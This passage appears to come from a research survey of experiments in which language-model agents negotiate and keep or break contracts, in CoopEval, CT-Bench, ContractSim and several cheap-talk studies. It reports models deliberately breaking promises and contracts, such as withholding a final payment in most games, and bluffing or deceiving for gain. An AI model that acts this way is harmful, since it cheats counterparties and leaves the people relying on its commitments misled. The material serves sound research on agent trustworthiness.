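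The players also didn't have to deposit anything in advance. The software could lower a player's score to −18, but a smart contract cannot collect money that a player has not locked up. Enforcing the same terms on a blockchain would require each player to deposit 21 points to gain 1 point from cooperation. Agents on a blockchain would therefore have a strong reason to propose smaller payments, but it is unknown whether these models would have found the right amount.

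The experiment also allowed only one contract per game. On a public blockchain, a player who has signed one contract can usually deploy another that changes the other players' incentives by adding payments. This could bring back the problem that Jackson and Wilkie found with one-sided promises. A clause against further contracts might help, but the first contract could enforce it only by detecting the second, which might be on another network or under a different account.

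Finally, every model in CoopEval was trying to earn points for itself. The threat of losing points works on such a player, but it would not deter an attacker who has hijacked someone else's agent. If the attacker also controls the other player, the contract would pay the penalty to the attacker.

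## CT-Bench, agreements in code compared with agreements in words

CoopEval's contracts consisted of two numbers, so nobody could disagree about what they meant. Most agreements start as a conversation that somebody has to turn into terms. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models negotiate in English and then enforced the agreements in different ways. Compiling the agreements into a coded record raised the players' joint reward, but leaving them in words did not, even though the players could not back out of either kind.

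### Crossing the board

CT-Bench adapts Colored Trails, a game that Gal, Grosz and colleagues presented in *Colored Trails* as a way to study decisions by people and computer agents. Two players start in one corner of a 4×4 board and try to reach the opposite corner. Moving onto a square costs one chip of its colour. The red player starts with 14 red chips, the blue player starts with 14 blue chips, and each also has 2 green chips. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left, and a player who doesn't scores nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, so if both players reach the goal in six moves, they score 140 points between them.

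The 80 boards differ in how much the players need each other. On 20 of them each player can finish alone. On another 20 neither can, and each needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40 the red player can finish alone, but the blue player needs at least one red chip.

In the main version, players promise to cover a certain number of each other's later moves instead of swapping chips immediately. A player who promised can still refuse when the other player wants to make the move. Covering it would lower their score by 5 points, so they gain by refusing if they need nothing more from the other player.

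Researchers had already tried unenforceable agreements in Colored Trails with human players. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) reports that players should break such agreements under standard game theory, but that in early trials an agent that did so against people usually failed to reach its goal. Keeping promises can also put an agent at a disadvantage. In *An adaptive agent for negotiating with people in different cultures* (Gal, Kraus and colleagues, 2011), people in Lebanon outscored an agent that was so reliable they could take advantage of it.

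The language models in CT-Bench broke 32% of their promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. Some players may have broken promises because they had run out of the right chips. The prompts also told each model that it was "a selfish agent who only cares about your own score", so the rates show how the models behave under that instruction, not by default.

### Three kinds of contract

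Before the first move, the players had up to eight turns to negotiate a contract. They could still make ordinary promises afterwards.

For tile payments in code, the players agree which squares each will pay for. A separate model, Qwen3-235B, turns the conversation into a structured record, which both players have to accept. When a player steps onto a listed square, the software takes the chip from the other player. If a player has agreed to pay but lacks the chip, their score immediately drops to zero.

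**Tile payments in words.** The players negotiate the same kind of terms, but the conversation is the contract. Qwen3-235B rereads it at every turn to check whether it covers the proposed move. If it does, the chip transfers automatically, as in the coded version.

**Points.** Each player agrees to hand over between 0 and 20 of its final points if it reaches the goal. This side payment can make helping the other player worthwhile, but it doesn't oblige anyone to pay for a move.

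In one published negotiation, two copies of GPT-4.1 agreed on six tile payments. Two of them would look like this in the coded format, where the numbers give the row and column of the square, counting from zero:

```
{
  "(0,1)": {"giver": "P-Blue", "receiver": "P-Red", "color": "Blue"},
  "(2,0)": {"giver": "P-Red", "receiver": "P-Blue", "color": "Red"}
}
```

The blue player had demanded an extra green chip, claiming it could finish without help. This was false, since neither player could finish alone on this board, and blue listed two red chips it was missing in the same message. The claim may have been a bluff or a mistake. On the routes the players described, the extra chip changed the expected scores from 75 for red and 65 for blue to 70 each.

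### Code helped the models that needed it

The joint reward below is a share of the 140 points available, averaged over all boards and models.

| Contract | Joint reward | Games in which both finish | Ordinary promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 60% | 32% |
| Tile payments in code | 0.89 | 79% | 29% |
| Tile payments in words | 0.75 | 57% | 33% |
| Points | 0.78 | 62% | 30% |

On the boards where each player needs the other, both players finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with tile payments written in code and 46% with tile payments written in words.

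The coded contract helped by reducing the number of promises the models made outside it by 38%, because the software already covered some of the squares. It did little to make the models more honest, since they still broke 29% of those promises.

Almost all of the improvement came from three of the six models.

| Model | Promises broken without a contract | Joint reward without a contract | Joint reward with tile payments in code |
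|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.82 |

Haiku and Maverick mostly kept their promises and had little room to improve. Scout is harder to explain, because it broke half its promises yet gained nothing from a contract it nearly always accepted.

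In a second version of the game, the players swap chips immediately, so there is no delay in which to cheat. The coded tile contract raised the joint reward only from 0.81 to 0.84 in this version, which supports the idea that the contract works by replacing promises that players could break.

All six models date from 2025, and most played each board only once under each type of contract. GPT-4.1 played each board five times. The ranking of the contracts stayed the same, but the share of games that both players finished under the contract written in words changed by 10 percentage points, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

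### A promise-keeper against a promise-breaker

In the main experiment each model played a copy of itself, so a model that broke promises faced an opponent that did the same. Wyse and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1 with two other models on the 20 boards where each player needs the other. These games resemble trade between strangers more closely.

Against Qwen3-30B, playing red, GPT-4.1 kept 34 of its 43 promises, while Qwen kept 6 of 102. Qwen averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2, because Qwen used GPT-4.1's chips to finish and then stopped cooperating. When tile payments were written into code, GPT-4.1 averaged 48.5 points and Qwen 65.2. The contract protected GPT-4.1, the more reliable player, and Qwen also did better because it could now get more help.

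The pairing with Haiku turned out differently. Haiku kept every promise it made to GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 kept most of its own. Together they scored between 130 and 134 points without a contract, depending on who played red, and about 120 with tile payments in code. These averages come from 20 games each, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but a contract can evidently lower the score even when the software charges no fee. With a contract, the players have to foresee which squares they will need, while a pair that can rely on promises can settle this during play.

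### Why words did worse

On the boards where each player needs the other, worded contracts covered about as many squares as coded ones, about 2.6 per game, or 1.3 per player. Each player needs two, so most pairs still had to arrange further help during the game.

Players with a worded contract proposed 1.4 further arrangements per game and accepted 0.7, compared with 3.0 and 1.4 for players with a coded contract. When they declined to trade, they cited the existing contract in their written reasoning 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with a coded contract. Wyse and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on a natural-language contract and overlook what it leaves out.

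That fits the numbers, but the coded and worded contracts differed in more than wording. The coded contract gave both players a short list of the squares it covered, which makes a missing square easier to notice than in a long conversation. It also gave players a second chance to refuse. They accepted 80% of coded tile contracts and 87% of worded ones, so the extra step may have caught some misunderstandings. Testing a worded contract with a plain-English summary that both players had to approve would help separate these explanations.

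Bad judging is a less likely cause. The judge model approved 1,155 moves and was wrong about only three, each time confusing a square with a nearby one. But this count doesn't include moves that an agreement covered and the judge wrongly refused, which would have hurt the players more.

### Who gains on an unequal board

On the 40 unequal boards, the coded tile contract raised the blue player's average reward by 68%. The red player, which could have finished alone, did not gain significantly.

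The scoring may explain this. Suppose the red player can complete a six-move route alone for 70 points, and the blue player needs one red chip for a move. If red covers that move and gets nothing in return, red finishes with 65 points and blue with 75. If blue covers one of red's moves in return, both finish with 70, which is what red would have scored alone. Red gains only if blue covers more moves than red does, but in 49% of the tile contracts on these boards the two sides covered equal numbers of squares. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to work out new routes that would have let red use its advantage.

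A points contract makes the advantage easier to use, because the players bargain over one number for each side. In a published example, red first demanded 20 points for its help. Blue offered 5, and red came down to 18. Blue then asked for 15 but said it would accept 18 if necessary, so red stayed at 18. If both took six-move routes and red paid for one of blue's moves, red would finish with 83 points and blue with 57, and both would do better than they could alone. Red would also have good reason to keep its promise, because refusing to pay would save it 5 points but lose it 18.

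Points contracts on unequal boards were often one-sided, and in 39% of cases only one player stood to receive anything. Both players beat their solo scores in only 10% of games with points contracts, 9% with worded contracts, 6% with coded tile contracts, and none without a contract. GPT-4.1 signed a points contract in every game but never achieved this result on these boards. Players agreed how to divide a gain but usually did not make the moves that would have produced it.

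The terms were also affected by which player spoke first and what the players knew about each other. The red player always opened the negotiation, and it got about 60% of the points even on boards where neither side had an advantage. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 on unequal boards, red negotiated a net 12.9 points when the players could see each other's positions, chips and best routes, and 5.1 when they couldn't. An owner whose agent is in the weaker position therefore has a reason to keep the agent's alternatives private.

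Smart contracts could further strengthen the stronger side's position. Red's threat to reject anything under 18 points wasn't credible, because accepting 15 would still have been better for it than finishing alone. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) shows that a player who can deploy a contract can make such threats credible by committing to an action that would otherwise be irrational. With a single contract, the result is the same as in a game where one player commits first and the other responds. If red could lock itself into rejecting anything under 18, blue would have to give it 18 points or score nothing. CT-Bench prevented this by requiring both players to sign.

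Unequal terms also arise when the parties start from similar positions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between models. The patience level set in an agent's prompt affected how the two sides divided the gains more than any other single factor. In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude agents trade belongings for 69 of its employees. Stronger models negotiated better prices, and the people with weaker agents did not notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. If code enforces such a deal, an owner who later discovers the poor terms may be unable to undo it.

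### Mistakes that come before enforcement

The coded contract was only as good as its terms, which language models produced in two steps. First, the players had to negotiate useful terms. In the six-payment example, the red player offered a red chip for the goal square, which is green, and left out a red square that the blue player had to cross. The blue player noticed, but if it had accepted, the software would have carried out the contract exactly and left the blue player stuck three moves from the goal unless it arranged more help.

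The judge model then turned the conversation into the record. The published error count covers its rulings on contracts written in words, but not these translations. Both players saw each record before accepting it, which should catch many errors, but the same models had made mistakes about the board.

Translation is much harder for ordinary smart contracts. In *Measuring Where Intent Gets Lost in Agentic Smart Contract Synthesis*, Goel, Gliozzo and colleagues (2026) had a model describe existing contracts in plain English, had models write new contracts from the descriptions, and compared how the two behaved. On 500 contracts, code written in one attempt matched the original in 53.9% of the test steps. A redesigned process that included asking a simulated client questions before writing the code raised this to 72.9%. That figure is probably optimistic, because the simulated client could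 read the original code.

One description didn't say who could use the contract. The model followed a common convention and let only an owner pause it, although the original let anyone do so. Because of this and a withdrawal rule the model invented, the new contract matched only 25% of the test transactions. The match rose to 100% after a single answer from the client, that every operation was open to everyone.

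In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, an interview published by ARIA, a British research funding agency, Samuele Marro describes a project in which agents themselves negotiated agreements, wrote them as smart contracts and used the contracts to enforce the terms. He doesn't say how often the code matched what the agents had agreed. In CT-Bench, a wrong square loses an agent a few points, and the next game starts with fresh chips. A blockchain contract with the wrong terms would hold real money and enforce those terms as reliably as the right ones.

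## ContractSim, contracts that nothing enforces

In CoopEval and CT-Bench, software carried out every contract, so neither experiment could show whether models keep a contract they are free to break. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ContractSim, a simulation in which a customer and a caterer agree on a contract in ordinary English and then decide each week whether to follow it. The models complied on most turns, but they were the first to break the contract in 16% to 90% of games with a cooperative partner, depending on the model and its role.

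### Eleven weeks of catering

The customer has $200 and wants at least one pizza, one pasta and one soup in each of five deliveries. The customer pays in odd weeks and the supplier delivers in even weeks, so the last of the six payments falls in week 11, after the final delivery. The supplier starts with only $20 or $40, so it may need early payments to buy ingredients.

The game has six versions, which differ in how much the food is worth to the customer, how much money the supplier starts with and how uncertain supplies are. In the most uncertain versions, a unit of mozzarella costs $1 or $3, the supplier may receive as little as half of what it orders and pays for, and up to two units of each leftover ingredient spoil between deliveries. Only the supplier sees these prices and losses.

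The two sides have 50 rounds to agree on prices, quantities and payments. After that they cannot talk, renegotiate or get refunds, and the only penalty for a breach is whatever the other side does in response. The researchers tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, and told each model to maximize its own result, which is profit for the supplier and remaining money plus the value of the food received for the customer.

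### Why a good contract may not keep itself

The researchers also programmed three reference players:

- The complier always keeps its side of the contract and does as well as it can within the terms.
- The exploiter never pays or delivers anything.
- The conditional complier keeps the contract until the other side breaks it, then stops for good.

Suppose a customer gains $40 from a contract that both sides keep, and the last payment is $30. Once the final delivery has arrived, the customer can raise its gain to $70 by not paying, and even a supplier that complies only if the customer does has nothing left to withhold. Compliance is collectively rational because both sides prefer a kept contract to no contract, but in week 11 it is not rational for the customer individually.

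The prospect of further contracts can change this. Let *R* be a player's gain when both sides comply, *T* its gain from breaking a contract that the other side keeps, and *P* its gain when neither complies. If the other side notices every breach and never cooperates again, compliance pays when

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*),

where *δ* is the weight the player gives to the next contract relative to the current one. In the example, with *P* at zero, *δ* must be at least 30/70, or about 43%.

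Sajja and colleagues also give an argument for paying that doesn't depend on future contracts. The supplier would refuse to sign if it could foresee that the customer would keep the last $30 and that this would leave the supplier with a loss. So if the supplier can see the customer's plans, and the customer can hold itself to them, the customer does better by planning to pay. But a supplier that expected to earn $50 would still earn $20 after the breach, so it might sign anyway, and it may have no chance to retaliate when the breach comes at the end.

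### What the models agreed to

The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. If both sides complied conditionally, 84.9% of the contracts would leave each side at least as well off as with no deal, and the other 24 would leave at least one side worse off.

Most of the difficulty came from uncertainty. In the hardest version, only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average, compared with all nine in the four versions with little or no uncertainty. A simple program that opened with a high demand and gradually conceded could find deals that benefited both sides even in the hardest version.

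None of the contracts included optional clauses for things going wrong, such as letting the supplier substitute dishes or make up a shortfall the following week. The models added such clauses when a prompt suggested them, but the clauses did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil. In 14% to 32% of agreements, depending on the model, the supplier ended up with a worse contract than one the customer had already offered.

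### How often they broke the contract

To study compliance separately, the researchers wrote 180 contracts and had the models carry them out with the reference players as partners. This part included 4,860 games, about a third of which appear to have been between reference players. The table shows how the models behaved with a conditional complier, which never cheats first.

| Model and role | Games in which the model broke the contract first | Turns on which it complied before any breach by its partner | Average result compared with a conditional complier in the same role |
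|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, customer | 27.2% | 94.4% | +$3.30 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, customer | 44.4% | 91.9% | +$12.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, customer | 90.0% | 83.1% | +$22.30 |
| Claude Opus 5, supplier | 41.7% | 85.1% | +$5.00 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, supplier | 16.1% | 95.8% | −$8.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, supplier | 28.9% | 88.4% | +$5.70 |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically breached the contract by withholding the last payment after receiving all the food. Missing one payment in six gives a compliance rate of 83.3%, almost exactly the figure in the table. A model can therefore have a high compliance rate per turn and still cheat in nearly every game.

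Difficult terms do not explain the breaches. The models broke contracts about as often when a careful supplier had a 95% chance of fulfilling them as when it had a 55% chance, and a conditional complier in the supplier's role failed in only 2.8% of games.

The models were better at protecting themselves. Most soon stopped fulfilling their side of the contract when they faced an exploiter. As a supplier, GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing, because the first payment falls due before the first delivery. Claude was slower to stop and lost an average of $19.60 as a supplier. As a customer, it still made 22% of the payments that fell due after the supplier had failed to deliver.

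The story around the game also affected how often some models broke the contract first. The researchers presented one of the most uncertain versions as a contract for hotel cleaning or AI hosting instead of catering, with the same rules and proportionally larger sums. Averaged over both roles and all three reference players, Claude broke the contract first in 32% of catering games and 57% of AI hosting games. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 58% to 70%, while Gemini's barely changed.

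#### Were the breaches deliberate?

Claude Opus 5.5 read the models' written reasoning and their record of orders, deliveries and payments, and classified each first breach as deliberate, a misreading of the terms, or a result of poor planning, such as running out of cash or ingredients. It judged 93.6% of customers' breaches to be deliberate and the rest to be misreadings. Among suppliers' breaches, it judged 55.6% to be deliberate and attributed 35.6% to poor planning. It judged 89% of Claude's breaches as a supplier to be deliberate, compared with 28% of Gemini's.

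These labels are preliminary. A single model assigned them in one pass, and 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as a customer came with no usable reasoning. Some of the reasoning is explicit, though, as in a published example where Claude, as supplier, delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, then stopped because it would lose less by forfeiting the payments than by continuing to deliver.

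The setup probably encouraged breaches. The models had not negotiated these contracts, although the prompt said they had. The customer's prompt also stated that payments could be $0. The results show what models do when told to maximize their own gain, an instruction that an owner could plausibly give but might not.

### What a sentence in the prompt changed

The researchers then added an instruction not to break the contract first and to plan ahead so that the model would never have to. Another instruction told the model that it was playing a repeated game and might lose future contracts if it cheated. These instructions cut the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Telling the models only to plan ahead made no significant difference, which fits the finding that many breaches were deliberate.

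Each game used a fresh copy of the model, so there were no future contracts. The result shows that models respond to being told about repeated dealing. Real repeated dealing could have a different effect.

Compliance lowered the results of both sides. With both instructions, the customers' results fell towards those of a conditional complier, and the suppliers' results fell well below that level. An owner who cares only about money therefore has a reason to leave these instructions out. The instructions are also stated only in the prompt, so the other side cannot see them and the owner can delete them after signing.

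### Which breaches escrow would have stopped

The study did not test escrow, but the rules of the game make its effects fairly easy to work out. Suppose the customer locks the full price in a smart contract before the first delivery, and the contract releases the money on the agreed terms.

| Breach | Would escrow prevent it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The customer withholds the last payment | Yes | Somebody has to confirm the delivery |
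| The customer misreads the terms and pays too little | Yes | The code has to state the terms correctly |
| The supplier takes an early payment and delivers nothing | No | The customer recovers only the money still in escrow |
| The supplier stops because its costs exceed the remaining payments | No | The customer recovers the remaining payments but gets no food |
| The supplier runs out of cash or ingredients | No | Paying later could make this more common |

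The customer's only action is to pay, so escrow would prevent all of its breaches, including those GPT-5.6 Sol committed in 90% of games. Confirming delivery is easy in ContractSim because the software counts the dishes, but a real caterer would also depend on an evaluator, who could make mistakes.

One of the study's contracts shows why the supplier is harder to bind. Each delivery must include two of each dish, worth $36 at the agreed prices, or $180 for all five deliveries. The customer pays in six installments of $62, $68, $12, $31, $1 and $6. After the week 7 payment, the supplier has received $173 and can expect only $7 more for the last two deliveries. Leaving aside the contract's clauses for shortfalls, each delivery needs four units of each ingredient, which cost $24 at average prices even if nothing goes missing. A supplier with no stock would therefore save about $48 by stopping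 at that point and lose only the remaining $7.

An escrow that followed this schedule would return $7 to a customer who had paid $173 for $108 worth of food. If it released $36 after each delivery instead, the customer would never pay for food that hadn't arrived. The supplier would usually have a reason to continue, though it might still stop in a week when ingredients cost more than $36.

The supplier also needs money before it can deliver. It starts this contract with $40, but to be sure of receiving four units of each ingredient it must order eight, which costs $48 at average prices. The original schedule gives it $102 to spend before the first delivery. Under the safer schedule it has only the $40, so it might fail through no fault of its own.

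A deposit from the supplier would address the deliberate breach. Under the original schedule, the supplier gains $41 by stopping after week 7, so the deposit would have to be larger than that, but the supplier starts with less than $41. The contract could fund the deposit by holding back part of the early payments, but that would leave the supplier short of cash again. Suppliers who failed to deliver because of bad luck would also lose their deposits. Code could excuse them only if it could distinguish bad luck from unwillingness, and in this game only the supplier sees the prices and losses.

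### Promises in other games

Other experiments show models breaking non-binding promises, but the rates vary too much for any single figure to be a reliable guide. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models that they had publicly announced an action in a one-round game. The models did something else in 56.6% of cases, and most of them usually gave no sign in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. They took 72.9% of the opportunities to gain by breaking it without harming the group, and 38.4% of those to gain at the group's expense. Since the researchers had chosen the announcements, this is weak evidence about promises that models make themselves.

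In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote their own announcements and played ten rounds in groups of five. The same model could be honest in one game and not in another. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in a game about shared effort but broke 61.9% in a game where somebody had to volunteer to take a loss. GPT-5.2 broke between 15.3% and 96.7% of its announcements, depending on the game.

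Some broken announcements harm no one. In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each gets 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but any individual gains by ordering the expensive one. Groups of Llama 4 Maverick agents broke 98.4% of their announcements by promising to order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, which left everyone better off.

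Mixed groups did worse. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The Llama agent seemed to treat the others' announcements as commitments, while the Claude agents did not. Agents from different companies could have the same problem when they trade, because one agent can't tell from the words "I will pay on Friday" how seriously the other takes them.

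#### When talk alone helps

Unenforced agreements can still be useful. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu et al., 2026), models and people played a conquest game similar to Risk, in which players could make private deals and break them freely. The models kept 70.2% of their agreements and the people 65.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents that could negotiate won 22.2% of games, compared with 12.3% for those that could not. But prompting agents to deceive when necessary raised their win rate to 32.7%. Only one player can win, so these figures show that negotiating helps a player who does it well, but not whether it helps the group.

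Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, found that messages between agents benefited both sides. Pairs drawn from four small open-weight models played ten rounds of simple games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with or without a one-sentence message before each move. With messages, the share of rounds in which both players cooperated was 26 to 30 percentage points higher, depending on the game, and average payoffs also rose.

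Part of this improvement may come from steadier play rather than trust. Without messages, two of the models usually switched actions every round, even in a game where one action was always better. Messages made them settle on one action, usually the cooperative one. Larger models that already play steadily might gain less from messages.

#### Who can cancel a promise

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested when models keep or drop promises in a simulated workplace chat with several participants. Larger models, and models that reasoned before answering, dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to, even someone to whom they had promised nothing. Smaller models made the opposite mistake, keeping promises even after the person they had promised released them. Nearly all the models also resumed a cancelled promise when a bystander reinstated it.

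A rule about who may release a promise and a record of whether the promise was still in force both helped. An escrow contract has both, since its code specifies which accounts can release the money and records whether they have.
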